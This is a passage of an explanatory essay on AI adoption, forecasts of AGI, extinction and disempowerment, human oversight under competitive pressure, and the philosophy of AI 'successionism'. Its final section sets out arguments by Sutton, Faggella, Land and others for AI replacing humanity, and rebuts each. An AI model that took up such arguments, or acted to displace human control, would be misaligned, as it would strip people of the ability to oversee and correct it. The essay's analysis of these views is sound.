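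Surveys of American companies broadly support them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. TechInformed, citing a paper by another government agency, reports that the figure was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by about 2030. Older figures are much lower but not comparable, because until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

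Counting firms makes AI adoption look slower than it is for workers. Large companies use AI more, so the 18% of firms using it employed about 32% of the workforce. People also use AI without waiting for their employers to adopt it. In a separate survey, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work by November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). But both kinds of survey count very light use, such as drafting marketing emails, which is far from letting AI run a business.

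Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their argument doesn't depend on rapid change. Slow change may even be harder to resist, because no single step seems worth opposing. New companies could also avoid much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since they have no existing staff or habits to change. If these companies were much cheaper, older ones would have to copy them or close.

For the next ten years, however, a delay matters a great deal. If institutions need 30 years to hand most of their decisions to AI, people will still have plenty of power in 2036. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war over Taiwan, for example, could interrupt that progress by stopping the supply of chips. Displacement could too, because millions of newly unemployed voters would give politicians a strong reason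 to step in.

### Would the tasks AI can't do keep people necessary?

People can stay useful even if AI is adopted quickly. Jobs often have parts that AI does badly, and the slowest part limits how fast the whole job gets done.

Suppose 10% of some work, measured by time, has to stay at human speed, and AI does the other 90% *k* times as fast. The overall speed-up is then 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*k*). If AI is 10 times as fast at its part, the whole goes 5.3 times as fast, and if AI is 100 times as fast, the whole goes 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make the whole go more than 10 times as fast.

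This could be very good for workers. If customers wanted ten times as much of everything, the remaining 10% of tasks would keep everyone as busy as they are today, and each person's work would support ten times the output. But if demand only tripled, companies would need only 30% of today's working hours.

The limit also holds only while people still do that 10% of the work. If AI learned to do nine tenths of what remained, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Companies would also have a growing reason to remove people from the remaining work, even before AI could do it well.

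| Speed of AI at its 90% of the work | Overall speed with people doing 10% | Overall speed with AI doing everything | Effect of removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times human speed | 1.8 times | 2 times | 1.1 times as fast |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 10 times | 1.9 times as fast |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 100 times | 10.9 times as fast |

If a bank keeps a person to approve each loan, and approval was a tenth of the work before AI, then AI that does the rest at twice human speed leaves the bank only slightly slower than a rival that automates approval too. When AI works at a hundred times human speed, the bank is about 11 times slower, and the rival may accept some bad loans in exchange for lending faster. The better AI gets at the rest of the work, the more human approval puts a bank at a disadvantage, and this approval is how people stay in control.

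Being necessary wouldn't guarantee people good pay or much influence either. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart in which wages rise as automation advances, then collapse before AI can do everything. Each worker becomes more valuable while machines handle some tasks and people are scarce in the others, but later too many people compete for the few tasks left.

Most people would not be among those AI still needed. If Cotra is right that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of workers, say 30 million, that is about one person in 270. Those workers could bargain hard by threatening to strike, but everyone else would have much less to bargain with.

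The difficulty of automating some work is therefore a stronger reason to expect people to keep jobs for the next ten years than to expect them to keep power forever. Many office workers could plausibly lose much of their bargaining power by 2036. People in general seem unlikely to lose power permanently by then, because governments would still need many soldiers, police officers and taxpayers, and most of the institutions people could use to change course would still exist.

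### Could people refuse?

Most Americans say they want limits on advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% includes people who would accept the technology once it is proven safe, so the survey doesn't show that a majority opposes superintelligence itself.

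In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Four in five chose the rules, and about one in ten chose speed. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 55% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

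These surveys all predate the incidents of 2026, which may have strengthened people's views. But respondents can say they want AI to slow down without giving anything up. The pollsters didn't ask whether people would pay more for a loan approved by a person, or whether they would still want rules if China had none. Many of the same people presumably use AI at work because it saves them time.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Such a ban would reduce the risk of a sudden takeover but would do less to prevent gradual displacement, which could happen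 with systems well short of superintelligence.

The laws now coming into effect have the same gap. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws are aimed at catastrophes, so a company could comply fully and still sell AI that replaces every clerk in the state government.

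The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires that people be able to oversee, override and switch off "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and the courts. But in 2026 the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where Ball's argument about soldiers applies most directly. And a right to override does little good if the official has 30 seconds for each case and no way to check the AI's reasoning.

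Competition makes refusal harder than the polls suggest. A company that keeps people in charge while its rivals don't may have higher costs, and a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. Both could prefer a world where everyone kept people in charge and still decide that it would be foolish to be the first to refuse. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who said that superintelligence could no longer be stopped, although he would have preferred a different outcome from the one he expected. If enough people in his position believe this, superintelligence will be harder to stop.

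A rule that binds every competitor can solve the problem. Airliners can fly themselves for most of a journey, but regulators still require two pilots on large passenger flights. No airline loses business by complying, because its competitors must comply too. Governments could likewise require a person to approve certain loans, sentences or dismissals, and give that person enough time to consider each decision properly.

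Rival armies would have to agree to such a rule, because nobody can impose it on them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side can verify that the other is complying. Nuclear launch is also an easy case, because neither government wants to start a nuclear war by mistake. Agreeing on a rule for drones would be much harder, because faster reactions win battles.

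People can also refuse automation without waiting for a government to act. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States went on strike for three days, partly over automation, and they later won a contract that limits it. They could do this because the ports couldn't run without them. If they had waited until the cranes could run without workers, they would have had to rely on persuading voters who like cheap imports.

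## What dates and odds do forecasters give, and why do they differ?

Some AI researchers think AGI already exists, while others expect it decades from now or never. They disagree partly because they mean different things by the term. People also confuse the arrival of AGI with AI becoming able to do all work, or with humanity losing control or dying out. Someone could expect AGI by 2030 and think it will almost certainly stay under control, or expect it in 2070 and think it will probably kill everyone.

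Even specialists don't always distinguish these events. In November 2026 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something closer to gradual disempowerment.

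### Dates for AGI and for automating all work

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and later checks them, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May. To meet its demanding standard for AGI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

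The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Superforecasters also gave 80%. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that AGI does arrive gives an overall chance of about 40%. In the same way, their 25% chance by 2039 and 75% chance by 2065 become 20% and 60%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. Their overall 50% date is therefore around 2057, and their overall chance by 2036 is somewhat under 20%. These conversions are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

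AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes its 2023 survey, in which they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, if science continued without disruption. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2042 in the edition AI Impacts published in September 2026.

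The 2023 survey also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the date for machines outperforming people at every task. The two dates should be close, since a machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to how the question is framed. Perhaps people think of nurses and plumbers when asked about occupations, and of benchmarks when asked about tasks. With a gap this large, neither date deserves much confidence.

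Forecasts are much earlier when AGI is defined more loosely. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. About two thirds, then, think AGI is already here or expect it by 2031. Yet 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough by 2031 too.

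In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can make predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The general system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, which takes some physical work.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates. It forecasts when AI will reach stages in automating research, such as the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for this stage from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). One reason was new measurements of time horizons. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower the 80%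 time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one year. This lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months, at four months per doubling.

The group made a much larger revision on November 10, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had implied only about a 20% chance of something similar by 2039. Zvi, who generally shares the group's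 concerns, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

### Odds of extinction or permanent disempowerment

Surveys of researchers usually ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so the answers don't show how much of the risk is extinction. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question.

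The newest median appears to be 10%. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attributes roughly that figure to AI Impacts. Hanania reports the same median from a December 2024 survey of researchers in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He doesn't name the survey, but it is probably also from AI Impacts, since the group ran one that year.

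Forecasting projects have asked about deaths more directly. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives its panel's odds of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute also held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters made and discussed forecasts over four months, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023).

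| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | About 0.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2030 | 0.3% |
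| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |

The results from 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has improved so much since then.

The mean answer in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. This happens when most people give low numbers and a few give very high ones. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 38 and 80%. Their median and mean are the same as the survey's, but the two most worried people account for almost three quarters of the total. The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean is closer to the right number for someone who gives each researcher an equal chance of being right. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, so neither number describes a consensus.

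The panel's 2% is lower than the researchers' 10%, even though a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much easier to cause than extinction. The two groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is, but their questions also differ. The panel's forecast stops at 2050 and leaves out any future in which people survive but permanently lose power. If the risk builds up evenly between 2030 and 2050, the panel's figures imply about a 0.8% chance of such a disaster by 2036. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which is over 12 times as high for a far worse outcome.

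A few well-informed people are worried about the coming months. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls his view an outlier. Most people in the AI safety community still think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

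Some alarming forecasts include events much less severe than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, so these answers are hardly evidence about extinction.

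Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of extinction risk altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that no validated method produced the numbers, which make vague intuitions look precise. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They are right that a 10% chance of extinction can't be checked against thousands of past forecasts, as a 10% chance of rain can. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on the risk, which could be large even if nobody can estimate it well.

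### What the disagreements are about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the present state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but this suggests that new evidence could settle part of the argument.

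The most important disagreement about dates is whether AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they restrict the model to futures that match the new figure, its median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, some of which don't assume any further acceleration, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

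All of this depends heavily on one imprecise estimate for one company, and Mother Jones notes that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure. Researchers already disagreed about the loop before these results. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

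Forecasters also disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still give very different dates for AGI. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and the staff of Mechanize, who don't think the scores bring AGI as close. Naam makes a similar case using records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. The AI Futures Project accepts part of the criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers, although that often means relying on programmers' own estimates.

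Physical work explains less of the disagreement about AGI, because the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project both leave it out of their definitions of AGI. It matters far more to whether AI could replace humanity, because someone who expects AI to automate all white-collar work by 2028 could still agree with Timothy B. Lee that machines will need people for decades.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

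Forecasters have often underestimated how capable AI would become. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

The institute's 2026 panel may have made a similar mistake. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already most of the increase the experts expected for the year.

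*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, AI will have reached this milestone well before 2040.

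But forecasters sometimes expect too much. Epoch AI found that forecasts for 2025 had overshot, but not by enough to justify changing one's views much. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, now only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance.

AI 2027, the best-known scenario, is harder to score. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that 2027 was close to the team's single most likely year for AI to take off, while Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time they published. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still think AI will probably take off later. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, the original forecast won't be proved wrong by that alone, although it would count heavily against the November revision.

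These forecasts can also change quickly. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, then sharply earlier in response to the recent evidence. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but revisions this large are a reason to expect more, in either direction.

Other forecasts may change too little. The review of AGI forecasting describes a "moving horizon", a tendency for forecasters to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small dataset. Counting from 2026, that range is 2041 to 2051, which includes both AI Impacts' 2042 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050.

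The panel's implied chance of under 20% for AGI by 2036 looks too low, because its members answered before METR's report on Anthropic and forecasters have missed several large advances. Their estimates of extinction risk could be wrong too, but having underestimated AI's ability at mathematics doesn't show that they also underestimate its danger.

### Who makes the forecasts

People who work at AI companies see unreleased models, so they may notice an acceleration before anyone else. They are also self-selected, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away is less likely to join a company trying to build it. Many employees own shares that would be worth more if investors believed AGI was close, although this gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the chance that it kills everyone.

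People who choose to work on AI safety, or to attend a talk about it, tend to be more worried than others. At a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50% before hearing the speakers. That was ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023.

Academics who publish on AI have less money at stake, but they may be too optimistic about their own field, and most have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters have a proven record, mostly on questions that are resolved within a year or two. Assuming that things will stay much as they are usually works well on such questions, but it would lead to poor forecasts if AI began to speed up AI research.

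The most alarmed forecasters also know and influence each other. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. One co-author of its report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. These ties don't make the forecasts wrong, but METR's report was the AI Futures Project's largest single reason for changing its dates, and it prompted many others to reconsider theirs, so those changes shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

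*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about extinction and disempowerment. Their answers centred on 10%, the same figure researchers now give, but the models learned about the subject largely from human writing, so their answers add little independent support for that estimate.

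## Why do some thinkers want AI to succeed humanity?

People who want AI to succeed humanity usually argue that it would continue evolution, that it could matter more morally than we do, that it would be our descendant, or that nobody can stop it. None of these arguments gives a good reason to replace living people, and many successionists' own values support delay.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people want AI to succeed humanity, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) describes a small but growing group of people who argue for this view, and he once belonged to it.

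Torres quotes a definition by the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, in which successionists think AI is "our rightful heir" and want to hand the world over to it, even if humans go extinct. On this definition, extinction is a price they would pay and need not be something they want. (Torres finds the term misleading because it leaves out people who want to become posthuman themselves.)

### From Butler to Faggella

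The idea is older than computers. In June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a New Zealand sheep farmer named Samuel Butler wrote a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, argued that machines were developing far faster than animals and that people were "creating our own successors". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on the period, notes that Butler imagined these successors free of human feelings such as jealousy, greed and guilt.

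Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought they might live quite comfortably, because the machines would need them for repairs and reproduction. He wrote that if humanity died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals. But he ended his letter, which is at least partly a joke, by calling for the destruction of every machine and saying that if people could no longer manage it, they were already slaves.

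Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of AI succeeding humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots would soon be able to perform almost every essential human function, including building and improving themselves. Human culture could then carry on without human genes, and our DNA would be "out of a job". He also described how people might become machines themselves. A robot surgeon would replace a patient's brain, a little at a time, with a computer simulation while the patient stayed awake.

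Moravec (1998) recalled that the book had forecast humanlike performance on a $10,000 personal computer within forty years, or by 2028. That date is close to some current forecasts for AGI, although today's best models need far more expensive hardware.

Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains, expected people to fight over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he calls those who want to build them "Cosmists" and those who would go to war to prevent it, because the machines might exterminate humanity, "Terrans". De Garis felt torn but leaned towards the Cosmists, even though he thought the war could kill billions of people later this century.

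The British philosopher Nick Land cares about knowledge of reality, however inhuman, and not about human welfare. He thinks people can best contribute to that knowledge by stepping aside. Mind Matters (2026) quotes an essay by Vincent Lê, who writes that Land finds joy in the thought that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Lê adds that many who call themselves accelerationists, after Land's philosophy, don't go this far and hope to revive conservative human traditions.

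Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more recent movement that began online in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes as Beff Jezos. In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Verdon claims that the universe favours matter that captures more energy and converts it into entropy, and that e/acc should help this process. The movement's founding text expresses no special loyalty to biological life. Many supporters, however, simply want faster economic growth, and the investor Marc Andreessen insists on the opposite of succession in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Kulveit also quotes, writing that people will always be "the masters of technology".

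The most eminent scientist to defend succession openly is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told a Toronto conference in June 2023 that giving advanced AI autonomy might one day be desirable, and even necessary. About two weeks later, in a talk called "AI Succession" for a Shanghai conference, he argued that people should prepare for succession and not fear it.

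Sutton developed the idea in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, describing a shift from beings such as people, who reproduce without understanding how they work, to designed beings that can be deliberately improved. He thought people should be proud of bringing this about. He also counted humans augmented by AI among the possible successors, so he wasn't necessarily predicting human extinction.

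Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, has done the most to turn the idea into a programme. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. He calls the full range of such powers "potentia", which Shapiro interprets as something like the spark of life. Faggella has also called for international coordination to stop companies from racing to build an unworthy successor.

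He also brings people together to discuss it. In June 2025, AI researchers and philosophers met at a San Francisco mansion for his "Worthy Successor" symposium. Samuel's May 2026 Vox article describes another, held in September 2025.

The main arguments these thinkers use can be set out as follows.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Evolution has produced more and more capable beings. AI would be the next step. It is good for this process to continue. | We should help AI succeed us. |
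| Moral worth | Beings with richer minds matter more. AI could have far richer minds than ours. Those who matter more have a stronger claim to the future. | AI would have a stronger claim to the future than humanity. |
| Descent | AI grows out of human knowledge, as children grow out of their parents. Parents should let their children inherit the world. | We should let AI inherit the world. |
| Inevitability | People can't stop AI from surpassing them. The most intelligent beings end up with the power. We should welcome what we can't prevent. | We should welcome succession. |

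Each argument depends on a moral premise as well as factual claims, so someone could accept everything successionists predict about AI's capabilities and still reject all four conclusions.

### Does evolution tell us what to do?

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* contains a popular version of the evolutionary story. As Shapiro summarises it, simple organisms can change only through evolution (Life 1.0), people can also learn (Life 2.0), and machines could redesign both their software and their hardware (Life 3.0). Shapiro finds this hard to fault, because no law of science requires people to remain superior to machines. He is right, but whether people should make way for Life 3.0 is a separate question. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

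Evolution explains why some things survive and others don't, but not which of them deserve to. It produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, but that doesn't mean we ought to help them do it. Butler believed that machines were the next stage of evolution, but he concluded that people should destroy them.

Verdon's appeal to physics has the same problem. A burning forest turns stored energy into heat much faster than a living one, but that is no reason to start a fire. And if the laws of physics make a future full of machines that use a lot of energy overwhelmingly likely, there is little need for a movement to bring it about.

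A successionist can reply that the trend has been good by our own standards, and that since we are glad apes evolved into humans, we should be glad if something better comes after us. *Why I am not a successionist* considers a version of this reply, in which anyone who approves of that evolution should also approve of an accurate but much faster simulation of it.

This is a better argument, but we are glad about an outcome that favored us. Our gladness doesn't show that the apes had a duty to produce us, much less to disappear. Their evolution into humans also took millions of years, and each generation raised its own young. The Neanderthals, who disappeared as our species spread across Europe and Asia, are a closer comparison. We can be glad to exist without thinking that the Neanderthals should have let us replace them.

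### Would a greater mind have a greater claim?

Faggella, quoted by Kulveit, hopes for an intelligence that is "above man as man is above rodents". Most people think a human life matters more than a mouse's, partly because people can love, plan and understand more. If an AI could do all of this far better, the same reasoning seems to put it above us.

But nobody knows whether an AI would experience anything. A system trained on human writing can describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any, so its descriptions of feelings are poor evidence that it has them. If such systems felt nothing, a universe full of them might contain brilliant engineering but no one to enjoy it. In that case, replacing humanity with them would destroy most of what makes the future worth having.

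In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and cared about things such as art, philosophy and science. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which today's AI systems don't have. There are already millions of copies of AI models, but he isn't sure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. A paperclip maximiser would study physics to help it make paperclips, but it might have no reason to write music.

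Successionists can answer that they want only a conscious successor, as Faggella does. That deals with the objection in principle, but it means waiting until someone can tell which machines are conscious, and there is no accepted test for that.

Even a conscious AI with a richer mind than ours wouldn't automatically be entitled to our place, just as someone who would enjoy your house more than you do has no right to evict you. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure from things than people do that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything they have. Most people take this as a reason to doubt that we should simply maximise happiness.

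Some successionists call this attitude speciesism, or prejudice in favour of one's own species, and compare it to racism. The comparison has some force. If an AI can suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because it runs on silicon. But campaigns against racism demanded equal treatment and didn't ask anyone to die out. Equal treatment would give conscious AI a place alongside people and protect people from AI that thought itself superior.

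### Are AIs our children?

Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children", and Sutton has compared AI to children whom we guide and teach but who eventually become their own beings. The comparison is partly right, since AI models learn from an enormous record of human thought and it would be natural for people to take pride in the result. Good parents also hope their children will do better than they did.

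But parents don't usually have children in order to be displaced by them. They grow old and die for other reasons, and the children inherit what is left. A couple who knew that their next child would probably take control of the household and might kill its siblings would have good reason not to have it. The comparison also obscures the fact that a few companies are creating these "children" on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom have had no say.

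*Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they spread more slowly and that future contains less total well-being than one that belongs to AI. It would accept a worthy AI successor only if human extinction were almost certain anyway. Kulveit likewise argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He allows, however, that some future version of humanity might choose to hand over to AI.

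A successionist might answer that our biological descendants in 10,000 years could be as foreign to us as any AI, so preferring them is arbitrary. This may be true, but the argument is much weaker when applied to children alive today, because their parents don't love them for some general quality that a machine could have more of.

The best answer to the consent objection is that succession could be voluntary. People might come to prefer AI companions and heirs, have fewer children and slowly die out without anyone violating their rights. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary.

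Voluntary extinction through low birth rates would take about a thousand years. If women everywhere had one child on average, the population would roughly halve with each generation, and it takes 33 halvings, at 30 years each, to get from eight billion people to one. Even if everyone stopped having children tomorrow, some people would still be alive in the 2130s. Extinction by 2036 would therefore require billions of people to die early, and no plausible account of consent would make those deaths voluntary. Voluntary disempowerment could happen much faster, since people can give up power without dying. But a majority who voted to hand power to AI permanently would also be deciding for those who voted against it and for people not yet born.

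### Should we welcome what we can't prevent?

Sutton gave Patel the clearest version of the argument that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable. He said that no single authority speaks for humanity or can decide for everyone how the world should be run. He also said that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

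The step about power is open to doubt. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the cleverest people don't rule most countries. Sutton would say that the cleverest people are only slightly cleverer than their rulers, and that a much larger gap would be decisive, as it has been between people and chimpanzees. The lack of a world government also doesn't make every technology unstoppable. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of human babies, and there is still no confirmed case of one. AI would be harder to stop because it is much more profitable than human cloning would be, but the example shows that people sometimes leave a possible technology unused.

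Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Everyone will die, but we still treat murder as a crime and try to cure cancer. When and how succession happens would matter a great deal to the people alive at the time.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of Mechanize make a similar argument about automation in an essay that Kulveit quotes. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to begin it. Even if that were true, waiting could give people years to prepare, which might be valuable.

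Sutton can reply that accepting succession is the safest way to prepare for it. He is suspicious of calls for central control over AI, which remind him of calls for central control over people, and he thinks fear makes cooperation harder. If AI is going to become more powerful than we are, it may be wise to treat it decently while we are still more powerful. But people can do that without wanting AI to take over.

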